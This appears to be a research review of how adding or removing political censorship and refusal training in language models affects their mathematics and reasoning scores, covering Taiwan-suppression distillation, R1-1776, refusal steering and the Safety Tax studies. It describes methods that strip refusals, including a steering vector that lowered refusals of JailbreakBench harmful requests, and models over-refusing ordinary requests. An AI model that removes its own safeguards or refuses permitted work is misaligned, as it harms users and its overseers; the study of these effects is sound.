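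Su and Zhang could still put an upper limit on the chance of forgetting some facts. The limit depends on two quantities that they measured before the test runs: a, the distance of a fact's margin from a boundary near zero, and R, a measure of how much the linear model's coefficients change during the run. A simplified limit that ignored R failed in 14 of 112 conditions, on a total of 34 facts, all of which had R at least as large as a. The full limit, which covers only facts with R smaller than a, held in every condition. Most of the facts it doesn't cover also survived, so the measurements can identify some facts that are likely to survive, but not which of the others the model will forget. The runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps, far fewer than a typical fine-tuning run.

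### What to expect from a small, distinctive suppression set

None of these experiments measured gradients on a topic-suppression dataset, so the following is inference. A model trained on a few hundred questions about Taiwan, each answered with nearly the same short refusal, should learn the answers quickly, and its gradients should then shrink. At each token, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the target token, so it becomes 99 times smaller as p rises from 0.01 to 0.99. If training stops soon afterwards, the weights will not have moved far.

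Questions about Taiwan have little in common with algebra. If the model recognises them by features that it rarely uses for equations, the dot product between their gradient and the gradient for mathematics should be small. Moderately similar subjects, such as the history of Hong Kong, are at greater risk of damage because they share many features with questions about Taiwan but need a different answer.

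The opening of the refusal is more likely to cause trouble. Every answer in the training set may begin with the same apology, and a model can lower its loss at first by making that apology more probable after any prompt. Mixing in ordinary questions with ordinary answers would penalise this shortcut, which should keep the change confined to the subject. If the set contained only refusals, the model would probably start refusing questions on other subjects before it showed any real loss of mathematical skill.

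A model trained to refuse should therefore score only slightly lower than a matched control on unrelated problems, and it could even score higher if the control's longer answers move the weights further. A drop of several points would be hard to explain by gradient conflict between refusing questions about Taiwan and solving algebra problems. More plausible causes would be training that continued long after the model had learned to refuse, a large step size, or refusals that taught a reasoning model to stop before reasoning.

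## Adding and removing political censorship in open models

Naseh and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether suppressing a topic harms other skills. They fine-tuned a small model seven times, varying the number of scripted answers about Taiwan in the training data from zero to thirty, and compared the mathematics and science scores. Other researchers have removed political censorship from finished Chinese models and checked whether their scores changed.

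### The Taiwan experiment

Naseh and colleagues first collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censors but three models from American companies treat as harmless. R1 answered 97.3 percent of them with a stock statement favourable to China and refused the rest. In both cases it left its reasoning trace empty.

The researchers then tested whether a smaller model would pick up this habit through distillation, which means training one model on text that another has written. They made seven versions of a published set of 1,000 worked reasoning examples by adding 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 questions about Taiwan with R1's scripted answers. They trained a separate copy of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on each version for five passes, then tested each copy on 200 other questions about Taiwan. GPT-4.1 judged which answers were censored.

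Ten scripted answers were enough to make the model censor 82 percent of the test questions. With thirty, which made up only 3 percent of the training examples, it censored 191 of the 200, or 95.5 percent. The benchmark scores were as follows:

| Taiwan examples added | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 0.167 | 0.338 | 0.770 |
| 0 (control) | 0.167 | 0.419 | 0.846 |
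| 1 | 0.100 | 0.419 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.460 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.230 | 0.460 | 0.822 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.449 | 0.810 |
| 20 | 0.167 | 0.430 | 0.828 |
| 30 | 0.200 | 0.434 | 0.812 |

The run with no Taiwan examples is nearly a matched control, since it used the same 1,000 reasoning examples and training settings. It had no neutral examples in place of the thirty Taiwan ones, but thirty short answers add little training.

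Naseh and colleagues conclude that performance was largely unaffected and sometimes improved. The AIME and GPQA scores are consistent with that conclusion. The control solved 5 of the 30 AIME problems, and the suppressed models solved between 3 and 7. On GPQA, the suppressed models averaged 44.2 percent and the control scored 41.9 percent. The standard error of a difference in GPQA scores is about 5 points, so the higher average is not evidence that censorship makes a model better at science questions.

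On MATH500, the control scored 84.6 percent and all six suppressed models scored lower, between 80.0 and 82.8 percent. Their average was 81.4 percent, 3.2 points below the control, or about 16 of the 500 problems.

### What one control run can show

If the two scores have independent errors, the standard error of the MATH500 difference is

√(0.846 × 0.154/500 + 0.814 × 0.186/500) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 points. The average loss of 3.2 points is 1.4 times that, and the largest loss, 4.6 points, is 1.9 times. None of the six losses would pass the usual test of significance by itself.

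All six suppressed models scored below the control, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because every comparison uses the same control run. If that run happened to score three points too high, all six models would appear damaged. Even if the Taiwan examples had no effect, the control would have a one-in-seven chance of scoring highest of the seven runs.

The suppressed models' MATH500 scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, which gives some idea of how much scores vary between training runs. If control runs vary as much and suppression has no effect, a control would score at least 3.2 points above or below the average of the six suppressed models only about 3 percent of the time. This suggests a real loss, but the calculation uses the test, out of three, on which the control did best, and six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

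However, the loss did not grow with the number of scripted answers. It was 3.6 points with one scripted answer among 1,001 examples, 1.8 with twenty, and 3.4 with thirty. One short answer about Taiwan seems unlikely to lower a model's mathematics score as much as thirty do, so a control that scored well by chance is a more plausible explanation.

For the model with thirty examples, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 8.1. A collapse in mathematical skill is therefore very unlikely, but the experiment can't distinguish no harm from a loss of a few points. Several control runs could make that distinction possible. If scores vary by about a point between runs, that variation would contribute a standard error of only 0.6 points to a comparison of five controls with five suppressed models.

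The suppressed models also kept most of the improvement from training on the reasoning examples. Across the three tests, which have 728 questions in total, the original model solved about 457, the control about 511, and the suppressed models between 491 and 509.

These results come from favourable conditions, because worked solutions outnumbered scripted answers by at least 33 to 1 and kept exercising the model's mathematical reasoning while it learned the censorship. A developer who adds censorship afterwards, without reasoning examples, loses that protection. Naseh and colleagues also tried replacing the scripted statements with one fixed refusal sentence. Ten of these refusals raised the censorship rate to 98.5 percent, against 82 percent for ten ordinary scripted answers. The researchers suggest that a model memorises identical answers more easily. They report no benchmark scores for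 that version, so the experiment doesn't show whether its most efficient method of suppression harmed the model's other skills.

### Censored neighbours and missing reasoning

Training on the Taiwan examples made the models censor other topics too, although their benchmark scores changed little. Naseh and colleagues asked each model 200 questions from ten other sensitive categories. Models trained on more Taiwan examples censored more of these questions, but the effect was weaker than on Taiwan itself.

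They also asked biology, chemistry and physics questions unrelated to Chinese politics. Models trained on more Taiwan examples more often gave a final answer without writing any reasoning first. This probably came from the format of the examples, in which every scripted answer followed an empty reasoning trace. The models appear to have learned to skip reasoning to some extent even when the question was not about the subject meant to trigger it.

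Naseh and colleagues point out that an answer without reasoning can still be right, but they don't report how many of these answers were. GPQA covers the same three sciences, and the suppressed models did no worse on it than the control. Either they seldom skipped their reasoning on those questions or skipping it did little damage. Skipping is still a concern, because reasoning models trained on DirectRefusal, a dataset of only short refusals, lost much more accuracy.

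*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a finished model, the 70B version of R1. DeepSeek made this version by training Meta's Llama on R1's output. In a balanced set of 300 refusals and ordinary answers, 96 percent of the refusals had an empty reasoning trace, but only 60 percent of the responses with an empty trace were refusals. The others included short answers to harmless questions and longer answers that repeated official Chinese positions.

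The researchers then cut off the reasoning on 100 harmless questions that the model normally answers. It refused three, including one about types of tea. An empty reasoning trace therefore accompanies censorship in this model but seldom causes a refusal by itself. The greater danger to the model's other skills is that it answers hard questions without working them out.

### R1-1776

If censorship lowers a model's general skill, removing the censorship might restore some of it. Perplexity, an American search company, tried to remove the censorship from R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity gathered 40,000 prompts on those topics, wrote factual answers with reasoning in R1's style, and fine-tuned R1 on the prompts and answers to produce R1-1776.

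On a set of 1,000 sensitive prompts, the original R1 censored about 85 percent and R1-1776 none. Scores on MMLU, MATH500 and DROP, a reading-comprehension test, changed by a few tenths of a point. On AIME 2024 the score went from 80.96 to 79.8 percent, which is about a third of one problem. Perplexity also released a 70B version and published a fuller comparison in Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*:

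| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship of Chinese subjects | 80.53 | 0.2 | −80.33 |
| AIME 2024 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 94.5 | 94.8 | +0.3 |
| MMLU | 88.52 | 88.40 | −0.12 |
| DROP | 84.55 | 84.83 | +0.28 |
| GPQA | 65.2 | 65.05 | −0.15 |
| Perplexity's internal tests, average | 47.64 | 48.4 | +0.76 |

Scores on the five public tests rose by an average of 0.06 points. Perplexity reported these figures for its own product. It ran the original 70B model only on MMLU and DROP, and took the other three public scores from DeepSeek's paper. Small differences in how two organisations run a test can shift a score by more than the changes in the table.

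It is also unclear how censored the 70B model was to begin with. Perplexity puts the rate at 80.53 percent, counting evasive or overly sanitised answers. Naseh and colleagues counted only refusals and set statements, and found them in 0.15 percent of the model's answers to their 10,030 questions. If the stricter definition is the better guide to what suppression training leaves behind, the 70B model had almost nothing to recover from. The full-size R1 is the better test because both groups found it heavily censored.

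The retraining seems to have made answers on the formerly censored subjects less accurate. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of their questions and compared R1-1776's answers with those of the original R1, which they had made to reason before replying. Two OpenAI models judged which answer in each pair was more factual. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 349 pairs and o3 did so in 375. A judge choosing at random would have picked it about 300 times, with a standard deviation of about 12.

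Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer willingly without making its answers correct. R1-1776, for example, described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 judged both statements false and noted that Qin had only signed the manifesto. A language model's preference may partly reflect style and is no substitute for a fact-check. But both judges leaned the same way by a wide margin, and the result is plausible for a model that had just been trained on 40,000 new examples.

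The retraining did not remove all of the censorship. Rager and colleagues found that the 70B version of R1-1776 answered freely at normal precision. When they stored its weights at 8-bit precision, a common way to save memory, it again refused in line with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party.

### Refusal Steering

Retraining can itself harm a model's other skills, which makes R1-1776 hard to interpret. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, avoided this problem by leaving the weights unchanged. Their method pushes the model away from refusing by adding a small fixed vector to its activations, the numbers it computes while it writes. They tested it on three Qwen models. Two are reasoning models with 80B and 4B weights, and the third is a 4B model that answers directly.

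In the refusal tests, a judge model counted an answer as a refusal if it repeated the government's position. The table gives each score as a percentage, before and after steering with the settings that removed most political refusals in the 80B model. JailbreakBench is a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Test | 80B reasoning | 4B reasoning | 4B direct |
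|---|---|---|---|
| Political refusals | 92.35 → 23.82 | 81.47 → 34.71 | 89.12 → 32.65 |
| JailbreakBench refusals | 99 → 99 | 98 → 78 | 99 → 55 |
| GSM8K | 96.66 → 96.13 | 95.00 → 95.07 | 93.40 → 93.63 |
| HumanEval | 95.73 → 93.90 | 87.20 → 86.59 | 73.78 → 73.17 |
| IFEval | 88.54 → 88.54 | 85.77 → 87.99 | 83.92 → 83.36 |
| MMLU-Pro engineering | 76.88 → 67.70 | 66.77 → 66.15 | 61.61 → 61.20 |
| MMLU-Pro health | 75.06 → 75.31 | 67.11 → 67.48 | 67.24 → 66.14 |
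| MMLU-Pro philosophy | 72.95 → 69.54 | 55.31 → 57.11 | 58.72 → 59.32 |

No change in the table looks like the recovery of a suppressed skill. Most changes are within sampling error, including the 80B model's loss of three problems on HumanEval. The exception is engineering, where the 80B model answered 745 of 969 questions correctly before steering and 656 after, a loss of 4.5 times its standard error.

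García-Ferrero and colleagues tried eight versions of the method on the 80B model, and engineering and GSM8K scores fell in all eight. The losses did not track the amount of censorship removed. The version with the largest loss on GSM8K, 5.8 points, still left the model refusing 67 percent of political questions. Interference from the added vector is a simpler explanation for the losses than the removal of censorship, so they don't show that censorship had been helping the model with engineering.

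García-Ferrero and colleagues also reversed the vector to make the 80B model refuse more. They tested it on questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing, and on 100 general requests. The model normally refused 25 percent of the political questions. They could raise this to nearly 50 percent with minimal effect on general requests, and to 72 percent with a modest rise in refusals of general requests. When they pushed the model to refuse every political question, it also refused most of the general requests. They report no mathematics or programming scores for these settings, so the experiment measures over-refusal but does not show the effect on other skills.

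Other researchers have edited or compressed R1 to remove the weights most closely associated with censorship. According to the overview *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the resulting models largely kept their benchmark performance.

### Why the absence of a gain is weak evidence

Removing censorship has two effects on a score:

change in score = skill recovered − cost of the removal.

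R1-1776 performs about as well as R1. That could mean that censorship had not reduced R1's skill, or that removing it restored, say, three points and the new training lost three. Experiments with harmless fine-tuning data showed that losses of that size are common. A gain would also have been ambiguous, because Perplexity's training answers contained reasoning and might have improved the model's reasoning directly. The missing comparison is a version of R1 fine-tuned on 40,000 answers about uncensored subjects. Steering changes no weights, but the engineering result shows that it can also reduce performance.

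Removing the censorship may also leave damage in place. Take the two-weight model again, with its mathematics loss of ½(w₁² + w₂²). This time it starts at (0, 0) with zero loss, and suppression training moves it to (3, 4), where the loss is 12.5. Suppose the censorship depends only on w₁. Retraining that returns w₁ to zero removes all the censorship, but the model ends at (0, 4) with a loss of 8. Almost two thirds of the mathematical damage remains, so comparing scores before and after retraining would underestimate the original harm.

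DeepSeek could also have trained R1 further on mathematics after introducing the censorship, and that training could have repaired the damage before Perplexity began its work. The comparison would then correctly show that the finished model had nothing to recover, but it would provide little evidence of how much censorship harms a model's other skills when a developer adds it last.

Some of the tests leave little room for improvement. The 80B Qwen model already solved 96.66 percent of GSM8K, so it could have gained at most 3.3 points. GPQA and AIME leave more room, and the R1-1776 results on them are evidence against censorship having caused a large loss that removing it would reverse. If removing the censorship had restored ten points on GPQA, the gain should have been visible.

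### What censored models still know

Suppression would be more likely to damage other skills if it erased facts, since that would require larger changes to what the model has learned. The evidence so far suggests that censored models retain most of the facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They wrote 90 questions and compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers would contain, using an uncensored OpenAI model and a second model to check them.

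The researchers asked each question ten times and counted a fact as produced if the model's answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking produced 26 percent of the facts. They then fine-tuned it on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the censored subjects, and it produced 73 percent. These examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have held them already.

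Even fine-tuning on ordinary chat data made the models' answers more truthful. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may undo some of the censorship, or that training on instruction-following data also makes models more honest. Honesty fell when they kept the same questions but used answers written by DeepSeek. When asked to assess their own answers as if another model had written them, the censored models identified false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

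The researchers started with 960 questions and kept those that Qwen answered least accurately, so the 26 percent figure shouldn't be taken as a general measure of its censorship. They also preferred questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully over questions that it always refused, which makes retained knowledge easier to find than in a random sample.

One result seems to contradict theirs. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) removed the component of four models' activations that distinguishes politically sensitive questions from others. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but it also stopped giving correct answers and made things up in about 72 percent of its replies. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period of open criticism under Mao.

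Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B stores its facts about these subjects together with the signal that they are sensitive, so removing the signal disrupts access to the facts. If so, the confabulation isn't evidence that censorship training had erased the facts, because the removal itself made them inaccessible. Some of the replies also came from settings strong enough to make the text incoherent.

The other three models never described the wrong event, which Frank presents as proof that they hold accurate knowledge despite the censorship. But human raters judged only two more answers accurate after the change than before it (17 of 32, up from 15). These models already answered many of the questions, so the experiment had little hidden knowledge to uncover.

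The training seems mainly to have changed whether and how the model expresses what it knows. The model still knows facts about Tiananmen, which makes it less likely that the training damaged related skills by overwriting a large body of knowledge. But keeping those facts doesn't show that the model has kept its skill at algebra.

### Learning finance from a censored model

In July 2026 the American company CTGT reported an experiment on whether a student model inherits its teacher model's censorship along with its skills. Albergotti (2026) described the study on the news site Semafor in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, posted the figures on the forum Hacker News under the username cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

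CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash as a teacher to train students built on GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, to solve finance problems. It then tested the teacher and students on 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a subject sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward famine with the Holodomor famine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with human scores on a sample of 96.

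On the main political questions, the teacher's scores for the two kinds of subject differed by 45.45 points, but every student stayed within 1 point of the model it had started from. This is not very surprising, because the finance data contained nothing sensitive about China, and cgorlla had expected it. Earlier research had found that a model can pass on traits through unrelated data, but mainly to a student that shares its starting weights. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS have different starting weights.

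The result agrees with the Taiwan experiment. Thirty scripted answers in the training data were enough to make a student model censor Taiwan, whereas finance answers from a censored teacher had no measurable effect on the student's answers to political questions. A developer can apparently use a censored model to teach another model an unrelated skill without passing on the censorship, at least when the two models come from different families.

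The study offers less evidence about skill. cgorlla reports that a 120B student model scored 83.61 percent on a test of financial reasoning, ahead of Kimi K3, a much larger Chinese model, at 81.93 percent. But that student had learned from its own corrected answers, so its score does not measure the value of learning from DeepSeek. The test also limited each answer to about 8,000 tokens, which cut Kimi off on some problems. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, Kimi scored 89.92 percent.

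CTGT has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells customised models to financial firms, and Gorlla told Albergotti that such firms hesitate to use anything based on Chinese models, partly because they fear inherited censorship. The company says the models it sells do not use Chinese ones. It has published its questions and scoring code, so others can check the result. The study tested only one pair of model families, and CTGT plans to repeat it with a Chinese student model, where transfer is more likely.

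### Forecasts that censorship would hold China back

In 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, several commentators expected censorship to slow Chinese AI. *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China’s online censorship?*, published by Global Voices, described the prospects for advanced Chinese chatbots as unclear for this reason. In *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy*, published in the South China Morning Post, the economist Stephen Roach argued that censorship and new draft rules for chatbots would constrain Chinese companies. In the version on interest.co.nz, he wrote that censorship "inserts a big 'if'" into China's future as an AI superpower.

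The stronger form of this forecast proved wrong within two years. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that, in DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, including AIME 2024, MATH500 and SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Later in 2025, García-Ferrero and colleagues described Chinese models as among the best open ones, despite their high rates of political refusal.

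DeepSeek's models became more censored as they became more capable. R1 was built from DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, and is much better at mathematics. Naseh and colleagues found that V3 censored only 13.4 percent of 10,030 questions they had chosen because R1 censored them. Choosing the questions this way exaggerates the difference between the two models.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) avoided that problem by using ten questions about Taiwan's status. DeepSeek Chat, an earlier model, passed five in Chinese, and R1 passed none. Ten questions are very few, though, and in a similar comparison Frank found that the gap depended heavily on the number of prompts. The Chinese model Kimi K2 refused questions about China 88 points more often than matched questions about the West with 8 prompts, but only 9 points more often with 32.

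R1's success shows that a developer can build a leading model and censor it heavily, but it doesn't establish that the censorship left the model's other skills intact. DeepSeek released no uncensored R1 trained in the same way, and such a model might have scored a point or two higher. General benchmarks would also miss a fault that appears only when a sensitive subject comes up, such as R1's tendency to write less secure code when a prompt contains certain political terms. The forecasts were also largely about regulation, which could hold back an industry by delaying products or making companies cautious about releasing them, even if it made no model less capable.

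## Refusal training that erodes step-by-step reasoning

The Taiwan experiment mixed a few scripted answers into a thousand worked solutions. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on refusals alone, and its average score on the same three tests fell by about half, from 63.40 to 32.49 percent.

### The Safety Tax experiment

The model, s1.1-32B, is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct further trained on 1,000 worked solutions to hard problems. This training improved its reasoning but also made it much more willing to answer harmful questions. Huang and colleagues then tried to restore its refusals with two sets of 1,000 harmful questions.

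In DirectRefusal, a set they built themselves, every answer is a refusal that follows the same short thought: "I should not answer this question!" The other set came from SafeChain, a collection of harmful and harmless requests answered with long reasoning traces. Huang and colleagues took only harmful requests from it, so in their set the trace considers the request and the answer then declines it. The researchers adjusted all the model's weights in five passes over each set. They then asked 1,000 new harmful questions and had a moderation model count the harmful answers. All figures are percentages:

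| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it reduced the number of test problems the model solved from 586 to 318, out of 728. Chance cannot explain a loss that large. The evidence of harm from SafeChain is much weaker. After that training, the model solved 548 problems, a loss of 5.2 percentage points. The table's average fell more, by 7.1 points, because it gives one AIME problem as much weight as 17 MATH500 problems, and the model solved three fewer AIME problems. The MATH500 loss is about 2.2 times its standard error, and the GPQA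 loss is about 1.4 times its standard error.

Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two other reasoning models:

| Model and measure | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, GPQA | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, harmful answers | 50.70 | 6.30 | 42.10 |
| LIMO-32B, GPQA | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 |
| LIMO-32B, harmful answers | 29.50 | 1.20 | 30.50 |

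DirectRefusal training lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain training lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 1.01 points, which is two questions out of 198 and well within sampling error. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain lowered the score so little because another DeepSeek model wrote its reasoning traces, so they resembled what this model already produced. After SafeChain training, LIMO scored 8 points lower, which may reflect a loss of reasoning ability, and became no safer.

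All of these runs used supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for the last stage of R1's safety training, and Huang and colleagues note that their result may not carry over to it.

### Below the original model

After DirectRefusal training, s1.1-32B scored lower than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model from which it was made by reasoning training. Most of the difference comes from MATH500, where the gap of 16.4 points is about five times its standard error. The gap was one problem on AIME and ten questions on GPQA. The refusal training therefore seems to have taken away more than the reasoning training had added.

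However, the reasoning training had already weakened the model in other ways. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, measured 67.07 percent on MMLU-Pro for the original Qwen model and 43.77 percent for s1.1-32B. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the scores were 77.26 and 37.34. If s1.1-32B stopped reasoning, it would have to answer directly with these altered weights, and it might do worse than the original model. A score below the original's therefore does not prove that the refusal training destroyed mathematical knowledge.

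The original model's score is also uncertain. *s1* (2025), the paper that introduced this family of reasoning models, lists 84.0 percent on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compared with 65.2 in the Safety Tax experiment. If the experiment's scoring missed correct answers written in Qwen's usual style, it might also have missed some from a model that refusal training had moved away from the s1.1 style.

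A follow-up paper, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), supports this concern. Xie, Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes. The model's GPQA score again fell to 35.4 percent, but its MATH500 score fell only 18 points, from 92.6 to 74.4, compared with 43 points in the earlier study. Its score on GSM8K, a much easier test of school arithmetic, fell 36 points, from 94.1 to 58.1. If the model had lost only the ability to work through long problems, it should have kept more of its GSM8K score, so some of the lost points probably came from refusals or replies that the scoring program could not read.

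### Why refusals might stop a model from reasoning

Every DirectRefusal example teaches the model to write the same six words in its reasoning trace and then decline. Nothing in the dataset discourages the model from writing them after any prompt. In five passes, the model trains on those words 5,000 times and never on a worked solution. If this behavior carries over to an AIME problem, the model will either refuse or guess an answer that normally takes pages of working.

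Skipping the reasoning trace also makes refusal more likely. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) forced several DeepSeek models to begin with an empty trace, without further training. The share of safe answers to a set of harmful requests rose from 36.4 to 99.7 percent for R1-7B and from 46.6 to 99.7 percent for R1-8B. Since refusing and skipping reasoning already go together in these models, training that rewards refusals could also strengthen the tendency to skip reasoning.

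This route is likely, but Huang and colleagues did not isolate it. They would have needed to measure how long the model reasoned on the test problems, how often it refused them, and how accurate it was when it did reason. They would also have needed a matched control trained on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts and answers. The SafeChain run is a partial substitute. It also taught the model to refuse 1,000 harmful questions, but the average score afterwards was 24 points higher than with DirectRefusal. Refusal by itself therefore probably didn't cause most of the damage, although the two training sets also differ in their questions and in who wrote the answers.

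Xie and colleagues came closer to a controlled test with s1.1-7B, a smaller model of the same family. They had it restate the DirectRefusal thoughts and answers in its own words, and then trained it on the restated versions. The next table gives accuracy averaged over GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and the share of safe replies averaged over three sets of harmful requests:

| Training of s1.1-7B | Reasoning accuracy | Safe replies |
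|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal, original wording | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, reworded | 48.7 | 96.3 |

After the rewording, the model still learned to refuse, but it lost 9 points instead of 39. Xie and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from training on text unlike the model's own. They show that a model's answers to MATH500 problems grew less similar to its original answers as its accuracy fell. That correlation would appear whatever the cause, because a model that refuses or skips its working writes something different. The smaller loss after rewording is better evidence, but the rewording also replaced one fixed thought with a thousand varied ones, and the variety may have helped.

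Including reasoning in the safety examples doesn't always prevent the damage. Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on R1-ACT, a safety set whose reasoning traces work through each request and assess whether it is harmful. Average accuracy fell to 21.1 percent, almost as low as with DirectRefusal. The model scored 4.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among up to ten choices would score about 10 percent. A score that far below chance is possible only if many replies contained no valid answer, either because the model refused, ran past the 5,000-token limit or used the wrong format.

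That study's scoring also penalized models that don't write in the s1.1 style. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 19.2 percent on MATH500, although Naseh and colleagues had measured 77.0 percent for the same model. The drop in s1.1-7B's MATH500 score after DirectRefusal, from 81.4 to 10.2 percent, probably reflects both a real loss and correct answers that the scoring failed to count.

### Losing the trace without refusals

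A reasoning model can stop producing reasoning traces even when its training contains no refusals. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each answer explained the chemistry and then gave a result, but had no separate reasoning trace. They trained with LoRA for three passes over the data, then tested each model on 256 questions from each of three tests.

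They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, contained some text and was clearly separate from the final answer. They did not require the reasoning to be correct. On chemistry, valid traces from Qwen3-8B fell from 73 percent of responses to none, while its accuracy rose from 28.9 to 54.1 percent. Someone looking only at the chemistry score would have seen a successful piece of training. On GSM8K, which tests a skill the training did not cover, the results were as follows for each model's default training format:

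| Model | Valid traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.4 → 60.2 | 95.3 → 79.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 99.6 → 44.9 | 96.5 → 41.4 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 93.8 → 58.6 | 85.9 → 69.9 |
| Nemotron-7B | 100 → 99.4 | 94.5 → 92.4 |

Qwen3-8B completed its reasoning less often after refusal training, but when it wrote a valid trace, it got the arithmetic right 98.4 percent of the time, slightly more often than before. Llama-R1-8B is a partial exception because its accuracy with a valid trace also fell, from 89.2 to 76.0 percent.

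Nearly all of the accuracy Qwen3-8B lost on GSM8K came from unfinished reasoning rather than skipped reasoning. After training, 21.7 percent of its responses had an empty trace and 18.2 percent had a truncated one, which never reached an answer. If the truncated responses all counted as wrong, as the figures from the untrained model imply, then about 93 percent of the responses with empty traces were right. School arithmetic is easy enough for the model to solve in the answer itself, and it had learned from the chemistry examples to explain its answers. AIME problems are much harder, and DirectRefusal trains a model to omit both the trace and the explanation, so skipping the trace probably lowered s1.1-32B's accuracy more.

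Twist and colleagues then kept the same chemistry answers, each with an empty trace in front, and changed only the loss, leaving out the empty trace so that the model got no reward for producing it. Qwen3-8B kept valid traces on 99.8 percent of GSM8K problems and scored 96.5 percent. The reward for an empty trace had therefore caused most of the damage to this model, and the chemistry almost none. The change helped Olmo-3-7B less, leaving it with 69.3 percent valid traces.

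These experiments show that a model can stop completing its traces without learning to refuse anything. None of the models were trained on refusals, so the experiments don't show that DirectRefusal worked this way. But they make that explanation more plausible than a conflict between refusing harmful requests and doing mathematics.

The loss also depends on context. After the chemistry training, Qwen3-8B wrote valid traces on 92 percent of programming problems, compared with 93.8 percent before. When Twist and colleagues trained it on mathematics word problems instead, traces disappeared on GSM8K but mostly survived in programming. The LessWrong post *why does off model sft degrade capabilities* tests this more directly. A model trained on an equal mixture of examples from two modes, each marked by a label in the prompt, later performed worse in only one of them. The post concludes that the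 model had learned context-specific habits and had not lost its general reasoning ability.

A model trained to avoid Taiwan might likewise skip its reasoning mainly on questions about Taiwan, if its training also includes examples of normal reasoning on other subjects. DirectRefusal does not include such examples.

### Why the SafeChain results differ

Huang and colleagues say their SafeChain result contradicts the original study, in which Jiang and colleagues found that training on the same collection preserved reasoning and sometimes improved it. But the two studies used the collection very differently. Jiang and colleagues trained on all 40,000 examples, of which 22,112 were harmless requests with helpful answers. Huang and colleagues selected 1,000 harmful requests, used a learning rate five times as high, and made five passes over the data instead of two.

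For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also trained on WJ-40K, a set with the same 40,000 requests but with answers that GPT-3.5 had written without reasoning traces. Each cell gives the score for R1-7B and then for R1-8B:

| Test | Before | SafeChain | WJ-40K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 / 74.1 | 79.5 / 74.1 | 75.7 / 69.7 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 / 86.6 | 83.6 / 83.2 | 79.4 / 70.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 / 16.7 | 33.3 / 43.3 | 33.3 / 16.7 |
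| HumanEval | 39.0 / 45.1 | 63.4 / 54.9 | 62.2 / 51.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3 / 40.4 | 39.6 / 40.5 | 14.5 / 17.4 |

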